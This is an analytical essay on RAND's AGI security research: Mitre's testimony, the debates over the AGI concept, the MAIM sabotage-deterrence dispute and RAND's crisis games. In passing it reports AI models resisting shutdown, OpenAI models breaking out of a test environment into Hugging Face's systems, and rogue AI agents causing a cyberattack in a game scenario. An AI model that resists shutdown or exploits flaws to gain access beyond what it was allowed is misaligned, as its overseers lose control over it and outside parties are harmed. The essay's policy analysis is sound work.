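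- **Empowered nonexperts.** A "malicious mentor" could take an amateur through the steps of making a dangerous weapon. Mitre added that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one.
- **Artificial entities.** An AI might act with enough independence to count as a player in world affairs, and in the extreme case resist being turned off.
- **Instability.** Countries and companies racing towards AGI might stumble into a conflict. What rivals believe about the technology could matter as much as what it can do.

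Mitre warned that work on one problem may make another worse. For example, if the Pentagon hurries to adopt AI to avoid falling behind, it may convince Beijing that China has nearly lost the race. In a video RAND published with the testimony, Mitre recommended that officials learn what the technology can do, since companies, not governments, are building it; that military staff experiment with it to find uses; and that the government write plans for emergencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough.

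His testimony offers little evidence for the word "plausible". Its main support is that leading labs are in "hot pursuit" of AGI, but a company's ambition is weak evidence that it will succeed, especially when the ambition attracts investors. Mitre had no room for a long defence in under three pages, but most of the later quarrel is about this step from ambition to plausibility.

### How the argument spread

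The Washington Times (2025) reported the next day that "the Rand Corporation" was warning lawmakers about "wonder weapons". Mitre had written in his first two footnotes that the opinions were his alone and should not be taken as RAND's, and that testimony is not a research publication. The newspaper also mentioned the shift in global power and the AI that resists shutdown, but left out the amateurs with weapons and the danger of the race itself.

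Senator Mike Rounds, the Republican who chaired the hearing, concluded that the Pentagon "must rapidly harness the advances of AI technologies" and needed outside partners who moved at "breakneck speed". He may have already held that view, since the senators had just come from a private meeting with Cyber Command, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and its AI office. But Mitre's advice to look for military uses fit that view, and his warning about racing apparently did not soften it.

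In May, Mitre, Predd, Jeff Alstott and Casey Dugan presented the argument at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. In June, Mitre spoke to the Strategic Multilayer Assessment (SMA), a Pentagon programme that brings outside experts to military planners. According to SMA's summary (2025), he compared AGI to a team of geniuses working together and said that the kind of wonder weapon he described did not yet exist.

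Not everyone who cited the paper was as cautious. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that expects powerful AI to give its owner a decisive advantage over every other state. For examples of the weapons this school has in mind, it cites RAND's paper and *Situational Awareness*, an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner that predicts overwhelming military superiority for whoever develops such AI first. Mitre and Predd had presented such a weapon as one possibility among several, alongside a problem in which adopting AI well matters more than developing it first.

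### Did RAND make AGI respectable?

No security official appears to have said publicly that RAND changed their mind about AGI. Mark Beall, the former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, came closest. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a May 2025 talk, Beall (2025) predicted a risk of major war on the path to AGI and said he thought "my colleagues at RAND" shared the assessment. He was borrowing RAND's credibility, though he did not need persuading himself. He also said that many in Washington were unaware that AGI might come soon, or discounted the possibility. The paper had been out for three months by then, so it had hardly transformed opinion.

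Mitre spent more than a decade at the Pentagon, advised its deputy secretary on data and AI, and was executive director of the 2018 National Defense Strategy. When he offered the five problems as a checklist for the next strategy, his audience was people doing his old job, who might have listened to him regardless of his employer.

The best sign of an effect on policy is a law that began as the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025). Rounds introduced the bill on 31 July 2025 to make the defence secretary set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". Congress put a version of it into the annual defence act, which became law on 18 December, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation. The new name leaves out AGI, but DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee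 on artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes a panel of top officers and officials, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, that must still write policy for systems that "approach or achieve" AGI. The committee must also study rivals' pursuit of AGI, the effect of advanced AI on commanders, and people's ability to override it, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

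These duties match Mitre's problems of systemic shifts and artificial entities fairly well. Like the Washington Times, DefenseScoop omits the problems of amateurs with weapons and of the race as a danger in itself.

Senator Rounds, who chaired Mitre's hearing, proposed the committee four months later, so RAND probably had some influence, though probably not a decisive one. Rounds already knew the subject well, having been one of the four senators who organised the Senate's AI forums in 2023. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also counts the committee among its own successes in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*.

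The White House was harder to persuade. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 did not mention AGI, and *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, welcomed the omission. The commentary called AGI "an arbitrary term" that mattered to industry insiders and asked for attention to how people deploy AI. Fourteen months later, official language had gone further than RAND's. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported on the Trump administration's new name for AI, and in November the Pentagon's AI office became the "Super Intelligence Office". According to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), the office kept its mission, programmes and contract offers, so the new name is no sign that it had accepted RAND's premise.

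RAND has had clearer success with scholars of war. In September 2025 it published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection produced with Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The contributors include James Fearon, known for a leading theory of why states fight wars that both sides would rather avoid. Scholars of that standing would probably not have written about AGI for a security think tank a few years earlier. But Mitre and Predd were among the editors, so the book is better evidence that RAND could recruit such scholars than that they had begun to take AGI seriously on their own.

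Perry World House also published the opposite view. Jon Lindsay of Georgia Tech, who studies technology and war, put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero". In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), he compared talk of AGI to religious prophecy and argued that AI companies, defence contractors and military buyers profit from it.

### Is AGI an empty word?

Hardly any critics of the idea of AGI appear to name RAND. They attack the premise that Mitre and Predd share with the AI companies, so their criticism applies to the paper only to the extent that the paper relies on that premise.

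The most direct attack comes from the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender, who wrote in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that the term "famously lacks a precise meaning" and that its definitions mostly suit whoever is selling it. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set the test as whether the system could generate $100 billion in profit. Hanna and Bender argue that the term helps companies avoid accountability and collect public money, and that the promise of AGI helped win support in the House for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. They advise anyone who hears of AGI's promise or threat to ask which social problems the speaker wants to paper over.

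The word's history partly counts against them. METR's *AGI*, a briefing on definitions, quotes one from 1997 that describes AI able to replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. That definition comes from writing on international security, where AGI was a military concern years before any of today's AI companies existed.

Hanna and Bender are right that the term "AGI" is vague, though, as the reception of Mitre's testimony shows. Mitre spoke of a "wide variety" of tasks, but DefenseScoop's explanation of the steering committee used IBM's definition, which requires an AI to match people at any task. By late 2026, the leading models arguably already met Mitre's definition but plainly failed IBM's. Officials who write a plan for AGI's arrival would therefore have trouble knowing when to use it.

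Bender has since extended the complaint to the whole field. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she argues that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and began as a label to attract funding. If so, the objection is less damaging to RAND than it first seems, because governments regulate AI anyway by replacing the vague term with something they can measure, as Biden's order did with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

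Four of Mitre's five problems would remain even if the term "AGI" were dropped. A wonder weapon requires only one skill, such as hacking. Researchers are already testing whether ordinary chatbots help amateurs with biological weapons. The agents that broke into Hugging Face left their test environment, though nobody had agreed that they were AGI. Instability requires only that rivals believe AGI is near. The fifth problem, a change in the basis of military power, comes closest to requiring general ability, but even that depends more on how armies use AI than on whether it counts as AGI.

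Experts and members of Congress reached a similar position at a January 2026 meeting that RAND staff attended, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They broadly agreed that advanced AI could pose serious risks even though timelines are uncertain and people contest the concept of AGI, and that these risks do not depend on a single technological milestone. Hanna and Bender could still reasonably ask why RAND put AGI in the title if the argument barely needs it. RAND probably did so because a paper on "very capable AI" would have attracted less notice, and attracting notice is close to what Hanna and Bender say the term is for.

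### A forecast where there could be a choice

The German advocacy group AlgorithmWatch objects to how the idea of AGI affects public debate. Loi and colleagues argue that people come to treat a guess about the future as a given, so they ask how to cope with superintelligence and stop asking whether anyone should build it, who should decide, and under what limits. They also accuse longtermists of false precision, arguing that a survey of experts' hunches about AGI is very different from a frequency observed in repeated trials. Their paper names Open Philanthropy as a source of influence, but it too criticizes the premise rather than RAND's paper.

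Mitre gives no probability, so the charge of false precision does not fit him. The complaint about inevitability fits rather well. He describes AGI as something that might "emerge", as if no one were choosing to build it, and his three recommendations all concern how the government should respond to what companies build, not whether they should build it. Congress can settle that question even if a cybersecurity subcommittee cannot, and Mitre was speaking to some of its members.

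Later events count against the idea that talk of AGI crowds out democratic questions. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development. They raised the question of whether to build superintelligence because they took the premise seriously. RAND's researchers have moved some way in this direction too. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that people will benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful control over their lives and the world stays stable enough to arrange that. The paper still more or less takes the arrival of powerful AI for granted.

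### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the effects of AI will be large but slow. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and people deciding to adopt those products. Invention can be quick, but the other steps depend on training workers, reorganising firms and writing rules, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects to take decades.

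*AGI is not a milestone*, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology about five weeks after Mitre's testimony, is almost a direct reply to his opening question, though it does not appear to name him or RAND. It argues that a company's declaration that it has built AGI "is not an actionable event" for businesses or policymakers. According to the piece, the atomic bomb was a real milestone because nobody could miss the explosion and the effects were immediate, whereas no particular level of ability would be visible as the threshold for AGI, and its effects would come only with adoption. The piece also separates capability, what a system can do in a test, from power, what people allow it to do in the world, and argues that a very capable system stays under control as long as people decline to hand it power.

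Narayanan and Kapoor think that the country that spreads AI through its economy will gain more than the country that builds AGI first. Mitre makes the same point about armies when discussing systemic shifts, citing the political scientist Michael Horowitz. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Mitre about wonder weapons, because they think AI knowledge spreads too fast for any state to keep a decisive lead.

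The break-in at Hugging Face challenged Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power. OpenAI had not chosen to give its models access to outside companies' systems, but the models gained it by exploiting software flaws. A very capable hacker can gain power without permission. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that OpenAI had supervised its tests badly, which is true, and that this was a human failure.

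Their position has become harder to use against RAND. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a research group that will look for early warnings that AI is automating AI research. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and maintain that institutions will determine the pace of its effects. Some of this was in the 2025 essay, but a security official could now get much the same list of things to monitor from them as from Mitre.

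### The case that AGI is not coming

Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and four co-authors go further, calling the expectation of imminent AGI "baseless" in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, published on 4 November 2026 (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026). They were answering AI company chiefs and a paper by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, which predicts that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028. RAND does not seem to be involved in this dispute. Hattiangadi and colleagues object that Chan's team gives no precise route to AGI, that progress could stall for lack of hardware, data or new ideas, and that nobody who knew how to build AGI would have waited to do it. They also ask why a machine should know how to build something cleverer than people if people do not.

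They also fear that the race itself could bring irreversible climate change closer. AI's energy use is set to reach 3 percent of world consumption by 2030, with much of that energy coming from fossil fuels.

Their argument about probability has a gap. They show that the path to AGI is uncertain and conclude that any rational estimate of the danger must be "vanishingly slim", but uncertainty alone does not make an event unlikely. Not knowing whether there are serious obstacles justifies a middling estimate, and a tiny one needs evidence that the obstacles exist. Their question about machines has also lost force, because people's failure to solve a problem no longer shows that a machine will fail too. In May 2026, as The Decoder reported, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946.

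Lindsay, who is just as sceptical, unintentionally gives a reason for planning. One of the ordinary dangers he wants officials to worry about is "miscalculation based on great expectations for AI". This is close to Mitre's account of instability, in which rivals' beliefs about AGI can be as dangerous as AGI itself. Such a miscalculation could happen even if Lindsay is right and AGI never comes. RAND's argument also applies to RAND, since each respected institution that tells officials a decisive weapon may be near raises expectations a little.

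### Planning for an event that may not happen

Mitre and Predd answer doubts about the premise by arguing that a planner need not believe it. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, the essay that launched their newsletter, they admit that timelines and consequences are uncertain and call AGI a "technically credible possibility". They write that assuming the opposite risks leaving the country "intellectually bankrupt the moment AGI arrives". Matan Chorev and Predd, in the *Foreign Affairs* essay that RAND reposted, added that leaders rarely get to choose their crises. The attacks of September 2001 ended George W. Bush's plan to reduce America's commitments abroad, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine upset Joe Biden's hope of stable relations with Moscow.

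This is how militaries think about most contingencies, and it is sound for cheap preparations. Suppose that a measure costs C and would prevent a loss of L if AGI came. On average it pays for itself when the chance of AGI is greater than

C ÷ L

If a programme of exercises and emergency plans costs $50 million and would prevent $100 billion in damage, it is worth having when the chance of that damage is above 1 in 2,000, which even a firm sceptic might concede. A measure that costs $50 billion and prevents the same damage needs a chance above one half, so its supporters would have to believe in AGI after all. AlgorithmWatch's objection applies when someone counts every future generation in L, because the threshold then falls almost to zero and any expense looks justified, but Mitre does not count them.

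So the reply covers most of what Mitre recommended in 2025 (learning, experimenting and writing plans), but not everything since proposed in the name of AGI. Beall wanted the government to prepare for nationalising AI development. The title of Chorev and Predd's essay, *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, also implies more than an open mind. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They prefer general resilience, such as better defences against cyberattack, which is useful either way. A rival may also see some preparations as a move in the race.

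### A million programmers, twenty months later

When Mitre testified, leading models could complete, about half the time, software tasks that took a skilled person roughly an hour. By November 2026 the figure was up to 27 hours for public models, or more than three working days, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on coding tasks, and that the length of task they could manage was doubling about every 3.6 months. (METR is RAND's partner in the Canary project and shares some of its donors, but its measurements are public.)

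Running the million copies in Mitre's example is easier than making each one good enough, because a finished model is a file and its developer can run as many copies as it has computing power for. The evidence on quality is mixed. FrontierCode 2.0, a test run by the coding company Cognition, grades AI-written changes by whether the person in charge of a software project would accept them. The best model in Anthropic's comparison that November, its own Claude Fable 5.2, scored 49.1 percent. A programmer in the top 1 percent would presumably do better. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended work. When they had agents carry out AI research and write it up, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

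In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. This gap is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, because people still have to decide what to build, check it, release it and find users.

Mitre, however, was concerned with the balance between cyberattack and defence, and what slows ordinary software hardly slows an attacker. An attacker needs no customers and no approval from a project's owner. Success is also easy to check, because the intruder either gets in or does not, and models have improved most at tasks that can be checked this way. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair their own flaws, but they have to test each repair and persuade every user to install it. The slowness that reassures Narayanan and Kapoor about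 the economy therefore puts defenders at a disadvantage.

The government responded to Mitre's question in June 2026, when it imposed export controls on Anthropic. It did so only days after an order that ruled out licensing, which suggests that officials were improvising and would have welcomed a plan. They were also reacting to two particular models, and did not need anyone to agree that either was AGI.

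## Disputes over deterrence and crisis games

Export controls worked on Anthropic because it is an American company. If a Chinese laboratory announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, Washington could not order it to switch the model off, nor could Beijing shut down an American one. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, published a strategy for that situation, proposing that states deter each other from racing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage such efforts. The RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected the same month in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*.

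### The logic of mutual sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). They argue that a state that alone had superhuman AI scientists might develop weapons fast enough to overwhelm everyone else, and that if it lost control of the AI, its neighbours would be in danger too. Other governments would therefore rather disrupt the project than wait, by covertly sabotaging a training run or, at the extreme, destroying the data centre. Once every government understands this, the threat should deter them all from racing for such a lead.

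*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, breaks the argument into three steps: China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence, it would then resort to sabotage, and the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Each step depends on the one before, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each step a 70 percent chance should give the whole argument about 34 percent.

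The same analysis separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the advice that they should. Much of the dispute comes from confusing the two. RAND objects most strongly to the advice. In reply, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) relies on the prediction. It argues that a race would invite sabotage whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that an agreed doctrine would at least make it more orderly.

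### Is there a decisive moment?

MAIM makes sense only if a lead in AI could quickly become overwhelming. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted this, since American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that months could be enough. If a country's AIs took over AI research entirely, which they call "intelligence recursion", that country might leap ahead before its rivals could respond.

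In early 2026 Mazarr, one of the three RAND critics, wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small advances, at different speeds in different fields, with years between a discovery and a product an army can use. He also notes that, by most reports, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and care as much about applying AI as about having the best model. If so, the first of the three steps does not hold at present.

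Mazarr instead predicted a series of smaller shocks, possibly beginning within months, including AI systems that cause harm outside anyone's control. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that summer. The forecast was good, and the evidence so far favors RAND's view, but no one has yet seen fully automated AI research, so a later leap is still possible.

Mazarr's position has also shifted, though he does not say so. One of the March 2025 objections was that a state could reach superintelligence before anyone attacked it and then block the attack. This assumes the sudden, decisive advantage that Mazarr now considers unlikely. The two positions are consistent if the objection was only meant to argue from MAIM's own assumptions, but a reader who accepts the newer essay has reason to give the older objection little weight.

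### Can a rival see the dash coming?

The RAND critics doubted that intelligence about another country's AI would ever be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because they saw no obvious threshold for attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion is such a threshold, and that most projections give rivals months or years between its start and superintelligence. They also argue that a red line can be vague. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no one has tested that threat by taking down the power grid.

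The comparison with the power grid fails on timing. Everyone notices a blackout, so the United States can wait for one and then respond. By Hendrycks and Khoja's account, MAIM works by pre-emption, so the threatening state must detect recursion from outside before it has visible effects. A laboratory can also hand research over to AI one task at a time, and satellite photographs of its data centre would look the same just before and just after the last human stepped back.

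A made-up example shows how much damage false alarms could do. Suppose that in any year there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is making a dash, and that spies detect nine dashes in ten but also raise a false alarm in one quiet year in ten. The chance that an alarm is real is then

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

About two attacks in three would hit a country that was not making a dash, even though the spies were rather good.

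Others reached RAND's conclusion. Jason Ross Arnold developed it in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, the magazine that Hendrycks edits. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists seven conditions for deterrence, including that the threatening state can monitor the red line. It draws on an earlier work by Mazarr and finds that MAIM, as proposed, does not meet the conditions. RAND's strategists and the people most convinced that AI will cause extinction seldom agree so closely. MIRI also credits Hendrycks and his co-authors with recognizing that states will not remain passive.

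RAND's argument is stronger on this point. The best reply to it is inspection, and Hendrycks and Khoja propose checks on the location of chips and AI-assisted visits to data centres. But inspectors need the rival's consent, which a state planning a dash would refuse.

### Would anyone believe the threat?

According to Mazarr, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat is not credible. Hendrycks and Khoja think much less would be enough, because the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground easily, the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile, and most laboratories have lax security.

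RAND's own research supports the view that AI companies are vulnerable to sabotage. Its report on model weights judged that no company could yet stop the strongest state attackers, and a hacker who can copy a model's weights can probably corrupt them too. A threat to spoil a training run is therefore quite believable, but the laboratory could restart the run and might lose only weeks. A lasting halt would take something closer to the bombing campaign that the RAND critics had in mind, and few would expect China to bomb a site in Texas to stop a training run.

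The two RAND projects also conflict with each other. If companies reached the higher security levels in the weights report, both theft and sabotage would become harder, which would weaken MAIM as a deterrent. RAND wants AI projects hardened, while Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening them in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

### Would a believable threat work?

Rehman and colleagues made a subtler objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argued that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked, so it might as well risk the attack.

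Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 points to a state, that losing its programme costs 50, and that sabotage succeeds with probability p. On average, racing is then worth

100(1 − p) − 50p

If a state also loses 50 points by halting, it does better to race unless sabotage is certain to succeed, as Rehman and colleagues argue. But Hendrycks and Khoja would apply the threat only to especially risky steps such as recursion, not to ordinary AI development. If the state loses only 10 points by giving up recursion, it does better to comply once p exceeds about 0.73.

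MAIM's defenders have the better argument here if sabotage succeeds about three times in four and the threatened state trusts its rivals to leave the rest of its AI industry alone after it complies. They add that MAIM would be useful even against a government determined to race, because each act of defiance would reveal its intentions and the cost of protecting its projects would slow it down. This is a much lower standard than deterrence, and by then both sides would be preparing for a fight.

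### Does sabotage escalate?

Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence. That distinction may matter legally, but it doesn't predict how a sabotaged state would respond. Hendrycks and Khoja cite American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme as precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States both do.

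Mazarr explains that the Cold War stayed cold under MAD because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation. MAIM, by contrast, depends on each side being able to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two differ and call the comparison unhelpful. That is fair, but it means they cannot cite MAD's success as evidence that MAIM would work.

The doctrine's defenders are more convincing when they say that the danger of miscalculation comes from the race itself. A state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might consider preventive war even without a doctrine, so what Mazarr and his colleagues called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" could arise anyway. A doctrine would still add to the risk, because armed forces would have to keep attacks ready and practise them, and the other side would see the practice. RAND's case is modestly stronger on this point.

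Opinion outside RAND is mixed. The political scientist Erica Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats MAIM as a leading example of technologists' hype. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by a group of alignment researchers, borrows the idea. In the scenario, governments delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each can destroy the other's computing power. Public research would largely solve the detection problem, but governments would have to agree to it first.

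### Resilience in place of threats

Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather better intelligence on AI abroad, keep up with the leaders and, above all, make itself hard to hurt, with better cybersecurity, backup systems and practice at working through disruption. (He asked ChatGPT to summarise the strategy and printed its answer, which he thought nicely put.)

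Mazarr's call for transparency about American intentions conflicts with his proposal to hide and disperse AI facilities so that nobody can destroy them in one strike. A rival who cannot find those facilities has more reason to fear them. The promise not to attack is also least reliable in the situation it is meant for, when one side believes the other is about to win. Still, much of the spending on resilience would help against criminals and accidents even if relations with China were excellent.

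Karl Mueller, another of the three critics, co-wrote a related plan in April 2026, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). It proposes that the United States protect its AI industry and learn to counter an adversary's new weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it, so that the country keeps its options however the technology develops. The strategy would not work if Hendrycks is right about sudden dominance.

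### The September 2025 collection

RAND's collection on the race to AGI brought in scholars who had no part in the exchange over MAIM. It is not an outside review, since RAND helped to commission the papers, Mitre and Predd were among the editors, and Mueller was a contributor. RAND paid for its part of the project with its own income and gifts from donors including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn. But the editors imposed no definition of AGI and edited the papers only lightly, and the contributors freely contradict one another.

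James Fearon disagrees most sharply with RAND's list of five problems. He doubts that AGI could produce a wonder weapon that cancels nuclear deterrence. An attacker would have to destroy every enemy warhead without testing the plan first, while the defender used decoys, moved weapons at random and kept systems off networks. Even if an attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 300 warheads, the chance of destroying them all would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent.

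That calculation assumes that each warhead survives or fails independently, and a single flaw in the defender's command system could make that assumption false. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, argues that a gap in AI capabilities could put deterrence at risk. Fearon's case still looks stronger as long as defenders can change their arrangements faster than an attacker can rehearse against them. He fears something closer to Mitre's third problem, in which AGI helps individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction or turn a society against itself.

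Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race to AGI would be safer. Kreps, a political scientist, sees the danger in the period before AGI, when governments guess at each other's progress, and suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argues that racing makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. He expects AI to be able to do most valuable computer work by 2027. The editors recognize that the answer depends on whether a race can be open. The dispute over MAIM suggests that it cannot stay open for long, because a state that reveals its progress also shows its rivals what to attack.

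Mueller's chapter applies ordinary deterrence theory to attacks on AGI projects. A state can deter an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, threatening to retaliate, or rewarding others for holding back. Retaliation is the hardest, because the victim of covert sabotage may not know whom to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja count this difficulty in MAIM's favour, since sabotage can deter even if nobody claims it. They don't address the risk that the victim will blame the wrong country.

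Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, cast doubt on the inspections that MAIM would eventually need. Military and civilian AI are often the same system, so inspecting one exposes the other. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for instance through watermarks or separate hardware, and would reward members with access to markets. The proposal is inventive, but a government could hide a military system by running it on unmarked civilian equipment, so members would learn most about those with nothing to hide.

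Kreps and colleagues accept that AGI could destabilise relations between great powers, but they dispute how it would do so. Jon Lindsay argued elsewhere on Perry World House's site that AGI is too vague or too remote to plan for, but none of them makes that argument. Someone who held that view would probably have declined the commission.

### Two hours in the Situation Room

RAND has also asked officials and experts to act out an AGI crisis. Its "Day After AGI" games adapt an older RAND method and run on a platform named Infinite Potential. Rich Girven, who works on the games, reported in autumn 2025 that his team had held 52 sessions on nine scenarios, for more than 1,400 hours of play. At two hours each, the sessions averaged about 13 players.

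*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how a session of the crisis game runs. RAND invites ten to sixteen people, chosen for their careers and knowledge, who need no preparation. Most play cabinet-level members of the National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players receive intelligence reports, question an expert, weigh options drafted by imaginary staff and agree on advice for the president. The facilitator then moves the story forward and the players repeat the process, while notetakers record what they ask for.

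In the "Robot Insurgency" game, a huge cyberattack hits the United States and nobody knows who launched it. About a week later, the players learn that AI agents loose on the world's networks are responsible. Across four sessions, players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. They asked for faster analysis of AI systems, tougher infrastructure and a plan written in advance.

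*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) was RAND's first report on the games. In the scenario, China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, while an American company says it has already reached AGI and asks Washington for help. Over six sessions, players wanted a credible way to check such a claim and a settled way to deal with the company.

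*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026), the largest report, covers 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026 on economic crisis and the roles of business and civil society. It reports that players in nearly every game feared that AGI would displace workers faster than safety nets could cope. RAND paid for the report from its own income, unrestricted gifts and investment fund.

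### What a game can teach

Nobody outside RAND appears to have published a critique of these games. The case for them rests on an argument that Smith and colleagues take from Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy. He argues that games help when people don't yet know which factors matter in a problem or how they affect one another, because players bring up considerations that a single analyst would miss and researchers can follow those up.

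RAND largely respects that limit in its caveats. Smith and colleagues call AGI hypothetical, acknowledge that its definition is disputed, and put off judgments about the best policy until they have many more runs. Girven says the goal is "not prediction but preparedness". But he also calls the sessions a "growing empirical base", and the November report opens with the claim that disruption "could outpace every tool the government currently has to respond". That claim is about the economy, but the evidence for it is what players said after RAND presented them with an economic crisis.

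The scenarios shape other findings too. In "Robot Insurgency" the designers hide the attacker's identity in the first half and reveal it in the second, so players unsurprisingly stressed the need to identify attackers. The list of missing capabilities is more informative, because the scenario did not dictate it.

Running 26 games instead of four gives much better evidence of what people like these players tend to think. If only 47 percent of such groups would raise a particular theme, there is still about a 5 percent chance that four out of four groups would raise it. For a theme to have the same chance of coming up in all 26 games, 89 percent of such groups would have to raise it. The extra games don't show whether the players, whom RAND chose, are right.

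Every player in the games is on the American side, so the games also cannot show how Chinese officials would react to sabotage or to a promise of restraint, which is the question that divides RAND from Hendrycks. A second team playing China would at least show how often each side misreads the other. RAND has not tested whether playing improves officials' decisions. Its researchers randomly assigned teams in the biological study and could do the same here, giving some officials a game and others a briefing paper, then putting both groups through a new simulated crisis.

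Later events have supported the choice of scenarios. AI agents got loose in 2026, though on a far smaller scale than in "Robot Insurgency", and the June export controls on Anthropic showed that the government lacked the settled procedure that players of "Two Moonshots" had asked for. The games were meant to improve preparedness, and they identified some of the right needs early. There is no sign yet that anyone in government has used the findings.

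### "Finding Common Ground"

In *Framing the Challenge*, RAND's AGI centre says its purpose is to build "analytic common ground" so that debate can get past definitions. Its main attempt to do this is a March 2026 paper by Predd and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the games. Predd and colleagues ask people who disagree about AI to work on concrete strategies for two goals that depend on each other, human control and stability between rival powers.

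Hendrycks and Mazarr could both accept those two goals and still disagree about whether to threaten data centres. Most disputes in this field are likewise about means and probabilities. The paper is more useful for testing proposals than for settling these disputes. For example, one can ask whether MAIM's standing threats would leave the world stable enough for anyone to build the rest, and Mazarr would say no.

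No American critic seems to have answered the paper by Predd and colleagues at any length. The most visible response came from an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, which introduced a Chinese translation three weeks after the paper appeared. The centre's editors were most struck by the idea that both rivals want to avoid losing the ability to decide their own course, which they called a limited but meaningful basis for cooperation. The centre added that the views were the authors' own, and a translation introduced by a research assistant is weak evidence of what Chinese officials think. Still, the paper has some readers in China, which any promise of mutual restraint would need.
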